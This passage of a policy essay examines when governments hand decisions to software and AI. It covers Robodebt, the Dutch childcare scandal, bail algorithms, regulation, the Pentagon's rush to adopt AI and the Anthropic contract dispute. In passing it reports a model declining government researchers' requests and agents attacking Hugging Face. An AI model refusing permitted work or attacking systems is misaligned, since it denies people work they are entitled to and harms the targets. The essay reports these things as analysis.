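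Australian social security legislation already allowed the department to use computer programs to make decisions, so the question in Pintarich's case did not arise. Robodebt was unlawful because an annual average is not evidence of what a person earned in a particular fortnight. It would have been equally unlawful if clerks had calculated the averages by hand.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

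The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance, usually in advance, and parents must pay part of the cost themselves. For years it reclaimed the whole allowance over small mistakes. Suppose a year's childcare cost €12,000, of which the allowance covered €10,800 and the parent owed €1,200. If she could show that she had paid only €1,000, she might have to return the whole €10,800 over a €200 shortfall. If officials labelled her a deliberate fraudster, she could not get an ordinary repayment plan.

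From 2013 the Dutch tax authority also used a self-learning model that scored applications by their risk of being wrong. Staff manually checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that staff received the score but not the reasons for it. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later judged this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

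A parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The compensation scheme has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, many of whom lost their savings or homes.

The model is only part of the explanation, and many accounts blame it too much. An anti-fraud team also targeted whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to hundreds of their customers at once, without needing a risk score. Ministers were under pressure to be tough after a 2013 scandal over benefit fraud by gangs from Bulgaria. In a 2017 memo, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, warned that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on the memo.

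A right to appeal to a human being protects people only if that person will correct the injustice. The Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so a parent who appealed before then was likely to lose even if a judge considered her case individually. Unlike the Australian officials, who got around the law, Dutch officials had the courts' support for much of what they did.

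### What the software did, and what people chose

The table separates the work of the software from the choices of officials and ministers.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of software | Simple rule written by people | Self-learning risk model |
| What it did | Averaged income and calculated debts | Chose applications for manual checks |
| What officials chose | To treat an average as proof and make claimants disprove it | To use nationality and reclaim everything for small errors |
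| What ministers chose | To pursue large savings without changing the law | To put fighting fraud first |
| Warning from inside | Legal advice of 2014 | Palmen's memo of 2017 |

Better software would not have fixed Robodebt. A student who earned A$26,000 in six months has the same annual total as one who earned it evenly over twelve, so no program can tell from that total alone which of them was overpaid. A learning model with more data might have predicted well whom to check, but a prediction is not proof of a debt. The department had used the same tax records safely for years while a discrepancy only prompted an officer to investigate. Robodebt went wrong when the department also had software establish the facts and issue the demand for payment.

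The software still mattered a great deal, because officers working by hand could never have sent 20,000 notices a week and would have spoken to people whose debts were obviously wrong. When the designers removed those conversations, the department lost its quickest source of complaints. The designers also left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

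In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, Danzig (2022) compares controlling intelligent machines to controlling junior officials. An office trains and tests new staff, puts them on probation, audits their work, and widens or removes their authority depending on the results. This is a useful standard for judging Robodebt, which went to full scale before anyone had properly evaluated the pilot. A new clerk would probably have lost the authority to issue debts if the tribunal kept overturning them. Danzig also points out that bureaucracies reduced people to entries on forms long before computers did. A claimant whom a machine misjudges might have fared no better with an overworked clerk, which is a reason to compare the records of machines and clerks.

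### The case for delegating more: bail in New York

The best-known study comparing officials with a machine concerns bail. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. At the time of the study, New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. The judge therefore had to make a prediction, which the state can later check for every defendant the judge releases.

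In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of about 750,000 New York City defendants from 2008 to 2013 to train an algorithm and test it on cases it had not seen. The algorithm used factors such as the charge, age and criminal record, but not race. They estimated that it could cut failures to appear in court by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear. The article calls failures to appear "crime" for short, so readers can easily mistake the 24.7% for a fall in robberies or assaults. The judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

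The algorithm is hard to evaluate because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The judges also saw things that the records left out, such as a defendant's manner or a relative who came to court. Suppose two young men have identical records and a judge jails the one who threatens to run away. An algorithm that predicted the same behavior from both would underestimate the jailed man's risk, and the researchers would give it credit for releasing him.

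The researchers partly solved this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Cases were assigned to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 15 fail to appear in court, and strict judges release 80, of whom 12 fail to appear. The researchers can take the 90 people whom the lenient judges released, exclude the ten whom the algorithm rates riskiest, as if they had been jailed, and count how many of the other 80 failed to appear. They can observe these outcomes because the lenient judges released all 90. If 9 failed to appear, compared with 12 for the strict judges, the algorithm has chosen better.

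The algorithm beat the stricter judges in tests of this kind, which is good evidence that it ranked defendants better. But the method can only show what happens when a machine jails more people than the lenient judges did, not what would happen if it released people whom even lenient judges jail. The headline estimates of 24.7% and 41.9% involve such releases, so the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved roughly like released ones with similar records. Those estimates are therefore less certain than the finding that judges rank defendants poorly.

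Judges may also have had aims other than the one the law gave them, such as preventing violence or letting a father keep his job. The researchers tested several other outcomes, including rearrest for violent crime, and still found gains. They also found that the algorithm could achieve its gains while jailing a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants, which is a strong argument against assuming that human decisions are fairer.

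In the simulation, the algorithm made the decisions, but in real courts a judge receives a score and may ignore it. Kentucky began requiring judges to consult a risk score in 2011. The economist Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly, and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. New York's potential gain therefore depends on judges giving up much of their discretion, and requiring that is harder to defend in law than giving them advice.

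Bail is also an unusually good case for delegation. The law specified one outcome, thousands of cases produced measurable results, and many judges had decided similar cases differently. A state must still choose how many people to jail to prevent one missed hearing. It could make that choice itself, publish it, and let a program rank defendants, as long as each defendant could point out a fact the program lacked.

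### European and British rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A parliament can therefore let a welfare office automate such decisions, but the office cannot do so on its own authority.

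An office might try to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign whatever the machine recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank drew "strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that caseworkers nearly always follow. The court did not define how strong the reliance must be, so an office whose reviewer rejects one score in twenty cannot be sure whether Article 22 applies.

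In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. Unless that proposal becomes law, the current wording and the SCHUFA judgment continue to apply.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, which include many that assess benefit claims, so that people can control them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard its output, and stop it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Experiments on human oversight give reason to doubt that being able to override a machine is enough, so offices could usefully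 spend the delay testing their reviewers.

Britain has loosened its rules. It kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new provisions that took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by machine on most lawful grounds. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide a human review on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as the health records used in disability benefit claims. The change moves protection from before the decision to after it. This may work for people who know they have been wronged and have time to complain, but many Robodebt recipients never received the first letter.

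### American and Australian rules

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued two memoranda to federal agencies, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. The first sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The second memorandum directs agencies to protect government data and avoid depending on one supplier. A later administration can withdraw both memoranda, and neither gives citizens a right to sue.

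Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), the government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. An article on Kate Chaney MP's website (2026) reports that the government was still consulting when an independent MP introduced her own bill in September 2026, and that it was unlikely to support the bill.

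Australian agencies have continued to automate. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes a tool, mandatory since November 2025, that sets older people's level of care funding from data that human assessors collect. Some people whose health had worsened asked for a reassessment and received a lower level, which the assessors could not override. The department had received 834 requests for internal review by mid-2026, but that number is hard to interpret without the total number of assessments and the share of reviews that succeeded. Still, an assessor who has met the person and sees an obvious error should be able to correct it, and the Senate has passed a bill to require this.

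A 2026 bill on disability insurance goes beyond the New Zealand approach. As drafted, it would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind. This would settle the question in Pintarich's case by treating a program's output as the mental step. Santow and Sacher argue that the bill should specify which decisions are safe to automate and add effective oversight and review. They have a good point, because the wording covers judging whether a disabled person needs a carer as well as calculating a sum, and giving a program legal authority to make that judgement does not make the judgement sound.

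Some of the newest laws may not cover automated systems that follow simple rules. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* notes that automated decisions range from payment formulas to machine learning. The EU's AI Act mainly covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. The table shows how the main rules would treat a scheme like Robodebt.

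| Rule | Position in late 2026 | Would it cover Robodebt's averaging? |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection, Article 22 | In force | Yes, where no official was meaningfully involved |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Probably not |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | In force since February 2026 | Yes, on the same condition |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Compliance deadline passed in April 2026 | Probably not, because people wrote the rule |
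| Australian framework | Under development | It should, since Robodebt prompted it |

A law that applies only to AI gives a public office a reason to describe its system as something simpler. A false debt harms a person just as much whether a neural network or a spreadsheet calculated it, so it is better to base legal protection on a decision's effect than on the technique behind it.

### When the system is secret

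These rules apply least to national security. The AI Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, M-25-21 excludes national security systems, and European and British data protection law also have exemptions. Some secrecy is necessary, since a smuggler who knew how a border agency scored cargo could pack containers to avoid suspicion. But secrecy can also hide errors. Publication, appeals and press reports exposed Robodebt, while an intelligence agency's targets may never learn that a machine has assessed them.

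The public depends instead on people with access to secrets, mainly government lawyers, legislators and a few judges. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from Ashley Deeks's book *The Double Black Box* (2025), explains why AI makes their work harder. The book's title refers to an opaque system inside a secret agency. A lawyer can ask a human analyst which facts led her to suspect someone, but may be unable to find out which factors an algorithm weighed. The lawyer may also not know what data the algorithm was trained on, particularly if a contractor supplied it. If the agency obtained some of that data without a required warrant, the illegality could carry over unnoticed into every later use of the algorithm.

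Deeks also expects power to shift from lawyers to engineers, who choose what the system should prioritise. An engineer who tunes a model to miss as few suspects as possible is also deciding how many innocent people the agency will investigate, perhaps without realising that this is a legal question. Deeks wants lawyers, ethicists and operators to work closely with engineers during the building and testing of these systems. This would help, but lawyers who join the project may become less willing to stop it.

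Judges rely on what agencies tell them. Deeks recalls that American intelligence officials once misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked and so misinformed the secret court that supervises them. Those tools did not use neural networks, so she reasonably expects more such errors with systems that their operators cannot explain. Congress also struggled to understand complex secret programs even before AI, and few members have staff with both the technical knowledge and the clearance to question an agency's claims.

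In 2014 a federal court in Oregon ruled that the US government had to give Americans on the No Fly List a better way to contest their listing, partly because officials had refused to explain it. The government then began giving some of them unclassified summaries of the reasons. If a model's score were the main reason for listing someone, officials might have little to summarise. They could disclose the score, but the person could not rebut it without knowing what it was based on.

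Contractors add to the secrecy. The US Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records, does not apply directly to companies, and the public seldom sees their contracts. If an error harms someone, the agency can blame the developer, who can blame the agency's data. Deeks notes that Volvo avoided this problem with its self-driving cars by accepting responsibility for accidents in advance. An agency could do the same by naming an official responsible for its software before using it.

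Reviewers can examine a secret system without publishing it. An inspector with a security clearance could run it on old cases with known outcomes, change one detail at a time to see whether nationality or religion affected the score, and give a judge the error rates. Such tests would have exposed Robodebt within days, because a few hundred files containing payslips would have shown that the income averages were wrong. They work less well for rare threats such as terrorism, where an agency may have only a few dozen confirmed cases and cannot know whom it missed.

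## Why do institutions hand over less, or more, than performance justifies?

An office with sound test results, a lawful basis and a working system of human review may still keep work that a machine does better, or hand over work that a machine does worse. The people who decide also have budgets, superiors and careers to think about. Surveys provide some evidence of what they think of AI, but less of how they act on those views.

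### What practitioners say

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 national security practitioners and experts answered more than 70 questions. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. One question asked which uses of AI they would put off limits.

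| Proposed red line | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Only people may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| No autonomous AI control of nuclear command systems | 89% |
| No autonomous military action that could escalate a conflict between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation of operations | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
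| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

Support is nearly unanimous at the top of the table, where governments already promise human control. It is much weaker for the line on lethal autonomy, which armies are debating. Even a random sample of 111 people would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so 56% is not firm evidence of a majority. Some people who did not choose that line may also have doubted its wording rather than the principle.

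Asked which functions could benefit most from AI, 78% of respondents named cybersecurity and defence capabilities, and 73% named intelligence analysis and early warning. Slow response was the most commonly cited gap in defences against AI threats (59%), but 62% ranked AI pushing decisions beyond the pace of human command among their top three military concerns. Only 10% would prioritise general-purpose, highly autonomous systems, which are close to what the largest AI companies are trying to build.

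The survey's sample probably over-represents people who already worry about AI, because the institute invited 350 people through professional networks and asked respondents to suggest others. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, has campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. One of the survey's leaders points out in Mauro (2026), *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, that the survey closed just before news broke of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. The same people might be more cautious now.

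### Officers and the public

Lushenko's October 2023 experiment at the US war colleges is better evidence of what changes an officer's mind. According to his account of the design, published by Brookings, officers read descriptions of imaginary systems in which nine features varied at random, including how the military would use the system, for what purpose and under what oversight. This let him estimate how much each feature affected their trust.

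Officers' trust in a system did not reliably predict whether they would approve its use. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may approve systems they do not trust, and called this a serious problem. This is not so strange, since officers carry out many policies they have doubts about, but it means an army cannot assume that sceptical officers will stop a bad system from reaching the field.

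Cadets may not be typical of the officers they will serve under. Defense One (2026) reports that West Point's special academic theme for 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine", and that cadets there resisted wrong AI advice better than the public did that year. Most of their future commanders trained before anyone taught such a course.

There is less evidence about the public. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and write that researchers still know little about how people think about military AI. An Ipsos poll in 28 countries, published in 2021 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, found 61% opposed to lethal autonomous weapons and 21% in favour. That opposition may not be firm. In a 2016 survey experiment by Michael Horowitz, Americans became significantly more supportive of developing such weapons when they read that other countries or armed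 groups were doing so. A government that wants public consent for these weapons therefore has a reason to tell people that its rivals are developing them.

### Seeing a machine make a mistake

People can reject a machine even after watching it beat a person. In five studies reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's future forecasts or a person's. In most of the studies, the forecasters used business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. Before choosing, participants saw the model, the person, both or neither make forecasts. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it do better than the person.

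Later experiments support part of this finding. Prahl and Van Swol (2017) found that after one bad recommendation, people cut their use of a computer's advice more sharply than their use of a person's. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people who had not seen any errors gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. People seem to expect a lot from a machine and then discount its advice heavily after it makes a mistake. One of Logg and colleagues' experiments included American national security professionals, who relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did and made less accurate forecasts as a result.

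Losing trust after an error can be reasonable. An analyst who sees a program label an obvious tractor as a tank has learned that it fails in ways she did not expect, and it will probably do so again until somebody retrains it. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had less reason to lose trust, because they had seen enough forecasts to compare the two records. In a 2018 follow-up, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and that they performed better as a result. An office could allow such adjustments to win over reluctant staff, although this would not necessarily help them catch serious errors.

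### Who takes the blame

An official who approves a machine may be blamed for its mistakes and get little credit for the human mistakes it prevents. Suppose caseworkers make h errors per 1,000 claims and a program would make m. If all errors are equally harmful, the office should delegate when m < h. But suppose the official expects blame B for each of the program's errors and blame C for each of the caseworkers'. She is better off delegating only when

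Bm < Ch, or m/h < C/B

If caseworkers make 50 errors and a program makes 20, the program is better. An official who expects three times as much blame for a program's error as for a caseworker's will still reject it, because 20 × 3 = 60, which is more than 50. If she instead expects half as much blame for a program's error, because the supplier or the clerk who signs the output takes the rest, she will accept a program that makes up to 100 errors. Officials' desire to avoid blame can therefore lead to too little delegation in one office and too much in another.

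Nobody has measured B and C in a real ministry, so this explanation is unproven, but the cases fit it. Detroit's police chief and his suppliers blamed investigators for a wrongful arrest based on facial recognition, and for years the officials who promoted Robodebt suffered little for its errors. An agency could make the two kinds of blame more equal by publishing the error rates of the old and new systems side by side, so that an official who keeps the worse system also has to justify her decision.

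### Scattered data and weak testing

Many of the institute's respondents thought data was a tighter constraint than computing power or talent. Military units keep records at different levels of secrecy, in separate systems that often cannot exchange information. Without access to the relevant records, a program will perform worse than it did in the laboratory. An office that notices this will rightly delegate less, but others may delegate too much. In the targeting of the Minab school, an analyst's note about changes at the site was in a system that was not connected to the main database.

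Secrecy also makes testing harder. A company whose engineers lack clearance cannot test its software on classified footage, and an army may be unable to share the software's failures with the people who could fix them. In roughly a quarter of their comments on what holds AI back in the military, the respondents blamed slow or outdated procurement. If approval takes two years, the army compares its staff with a two-year-old model, which can make delegation look worse than it is.

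Respondents also thought the government lacked the means to test AI systems independently. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they feared relying on industry expertise would leave the government open to capture by the companies it should be checking. Weak testing can lead institutions to hand over too little or too much, because officials lack the evidence that would persuade a cautious one to approve a good system or an eager one to reject a bad one. This may explain why respondents said their own community both overestimates and underestimates AI.

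### Orders to hurry

The strongest pressure to hand over more than performance justifies comes from the fear of falling behind. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be true of some systems, but applying it as a general rule means weighing the risks without examining the particular case. The rival's system may also be unreliable, in which case matching its schedule means repeating the rival's mistakes.

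Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth plans an Autonomous Warfare Command that would gather the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The targets in a 30 November memo, reported by Vincent, are to nominate its first commander by 7 January and have it operating by 1 October 2027. The command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

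In a letter of 19 October, the command's planners promised to use competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand and which to cut, and said that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", MeriTalk reports. Tying money to performance is a good safeguard against sales talk. But combat is a poor place to discover rare failures, because the army has already delegated the task by then. Staff at a headquarters created to spread autonomous systems will also find it awkward to report that one of them does worse than people.

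The September memorandum on counter-drone weapons goes further by changing what happens to officials who refuse requests. According to the Pentagon's announcement, carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, officials must treat delay as an operational risk and reuse earlier approvals and test data where relevant. Anyone who refuses a request must send written reasons to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. If an official does nothing for 30 days, the applicant notifies the secretary's office. The announcement mentions no duty to give reasons for an approval. The memorandum therefore exposes officials to more blame for refusing a request, but no more for approving one.

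Delay can lead to deaths. Suppose a base expects one drone attack every two months, and a new system would stop 60% of them. Three more months of testing would then let through an average of 0.9 attacks that the system would have stopped. Suppose the extra testing also has a 5% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise bring down a friendly aircraft, which saves an average of 0.05 aircraft. Waiting makes sense only if losing the aircraft is at least 18 times as bad as a successful drone attack. At a base that expects one attack every five years, the same delay lets through only 0.03 attacks, and waiting makes sense even if losing the aircraft is somewhat less bad than an attack. The memorandum is right to count delay as a risk, but it sets one deadline for every base even though that risk varies widely between them.

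Some of the memorandum's changes look sensible whether or not speed is the goal. The services no longer have to repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials may also grant temporary or conditional approvals when tests support them, which is better than permanent approval. The memorandum does not change the rules on using these weapons in operations.

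### Too much work for too few people

A staff shortage can make delegation attractive before anyone knows how well the machine performs. At the Pentagon, specially designated officials have until now had to decide how secret new information is. On 5 October, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial, to start within six months, of an AI-aided system for classifying sensitive information. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that if the trial succeeds, the system will become the single authoritative reference for all of the Pentagon's original classification decisions.

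The case for a machine is strong. The Air Force, which built the system, says the manual process has high error rates and often over-classifies, and the Pentagon has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. If reading a page took two minutes, clearing the backlog would take one person about 2,600 working years. No plausible hiring plan would cover that much work, so the realistic alternative to the machine is leaving most of the pages unread.

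Josh Wallin, a defence researcher at CNAS, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce mislabelling and that most of the information is probably not very sensitive. He also warned that a machine could misclassify faster, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from individually harmless documents. Wrongly releasing a page is much worse than wrongly withholding one, because the Pentagon can release a withheld page later but cannot recall one that an enemy has read. Even a program that wrongly released only one page in 10,000 would release 14,000 pages from the backlog by mistake. It would be safer to let the machine sort pages by how sensitive they seem, release the plainly harmless ones after sampling, and send the rest to people.

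Companies that defend networks face similar pressure. In a 2026 survey of 536 practitioners by the SANS Institute, a training organisation, 78% of organisations used AI in their cybersecurity strategy, up from 50% a year earlier. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges*, the share reporting significant shortcomings in threat detection and response rose from 45% to 63%. The tools may not have got worse, since more users will find more faults, but these organisations did not wait until they were satisfied with the tools before using them.

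### Speed with a limit

The Pentagon's instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software", which took effect on 8 September 2026, both encourages and restricts delegation. It tells the department to use AI to write and modernise software. But according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), developers must treat AI-written code as "unverified input" and put it through the same kinds of review and security testing as code written by hand. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety.

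Developers remain fully accountable for the code, whoever or whatever wrote it. This sets B equal to C in the blame calculation, so blame gives developers no reason to prefer a careless tool or avoid a good one. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. If a model turns out to produce a particular flaw, the department can find the programs that may contain it. MeriTalk adds that approved AI services must let designated authorities audit their use.

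Code suits this arrangement unusually well because a team can run it thousands of times before anyone depends on it, whereas a recommendation to bomb a building can't be tested that way. The rule also depends on having enough reviewers. If AI triples the amount of safety-critical code and the team stays the same size, each reviewer has a third of the time per line, and managers who want speed may define "safety-critical" narrowly. Developers could then be accountable for code they had no time to read. The department could check for this by planting known flaws in some changes and counting how many the reviewers find.

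### When the supplier sets the limits

Suppliers can also restrict what an institution delegates. Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon prohibited the use of its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. On 3 March he declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. American forces were reportedly using Claude in the war against Iran at the time.

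The Pentagon's best argument is that it needs reliable models, because one that refused a request during a battle could get people killed. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes two incidents that the government cited in court. Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had claimed that an operation the Pentagon might carry out would break its terms of use. A second, democratic argument is that a company's managers could change their terms at any time, and voters can't remove them as they can a government.

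Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to back down because he feared that the military would use the company's products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. Bot Mutiny reports that the company also argues that the ruling against it gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that he did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. A buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms can usually go elsewhere, but the Pentagon also barred its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department, which punishes the company as well as replacing it.

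In August a federal court in California held the Pentagon's action against Anthropic unlawful under a statute it read as requiring a bad motive. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the company's exclusion by two votes to one under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the risk depends on what Anthropic does, not why. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent. The majority asked only whether the secretary's decision was reasonable, so the ruling does not settle whether Anthropic's limits were wise.

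Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it. He bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, a small number for a forecast.

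OpenAI, another supplier, says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that description is accurate, the Pentagon has accepted limits from OpenAI similar to those it rejected from another company, and the wording and enforcement of the limits may matter more than their subject. Both companies' restrictions fall in the area where the surveyed practitioners were most divided. Legislation would be a firmer basis than a contract, and OpenAI says it supports laws on the riskiest military uses. But the limit the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in July covered only decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, on which almost everyone already agreed.

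### Can an office take the work back?

An institution that delegates too much can correct the mistake only if it can still do the work another way. The removal order against Claude shows that the Pentagon thought it could drop a supplier in six months. But switching models is much easier than returning the work to people, and a department that has dismissed its analysts may only be able to switch models.

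There is little direct evidence on taking tasks back from machines. One of the institute's respondents worried about "what redundancies AI silently eliminated, and what human skills atrophied", but that is not a measurement. In a 2025 study of Polish doctors, Budzyń and colleagues found that the doctors detected a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before they began using it, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. The study compared different patients before and after, so other changes may explain part of the fall, and it did not test whether practice would restore the skill.

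Older cases suggest that recovering a lost skill depends on what an institution has kept. The US Naval Academy dropped its course in navigating by the stars in the late 1990s and revived it in 2015, partly because it feared attacks on satellite navigation. This was fairly easy because the method had not changed and the textbooks still existed. Relearning how to make Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, was far harder. When the United States needed more of it in the 2000s, it had kept few records and almost everyone who knew how to make it had left, so producing it again took years. An office that automates a task and lets its experts retire could end up in the same position, although no machine had taken over the work on Fogbank.

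Rebuilding a workforce takes time because experienced people have to train the new ones. Suppose an agency once had 200 imagery analysts, and each experienced analyst can train two newcomers over two years. If the agency has kept 20, it will have 60 after two years and 180 after four, so it will need a third round of training to reach 200. If it has kept 70, it will have 210 after two years. Paying 50 more analysts therefore shortens the rebuilding by about four years, even if nobody leaves and the trainers have no other work.

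Even a full staff may be unable to take over the machine's workload. Robodebt sent as many notices in a week as officers had once reviewed in a year, so returning to manual checks meant pursuing far fewer debts. An office in that position should decide which work to drop before the system fails. It also needs people to keep deciding a random sample of cases unaided. This preserves some of their skill and gives the office a current human error rate, which it needs to judge whether taking the work back would be an improvement.
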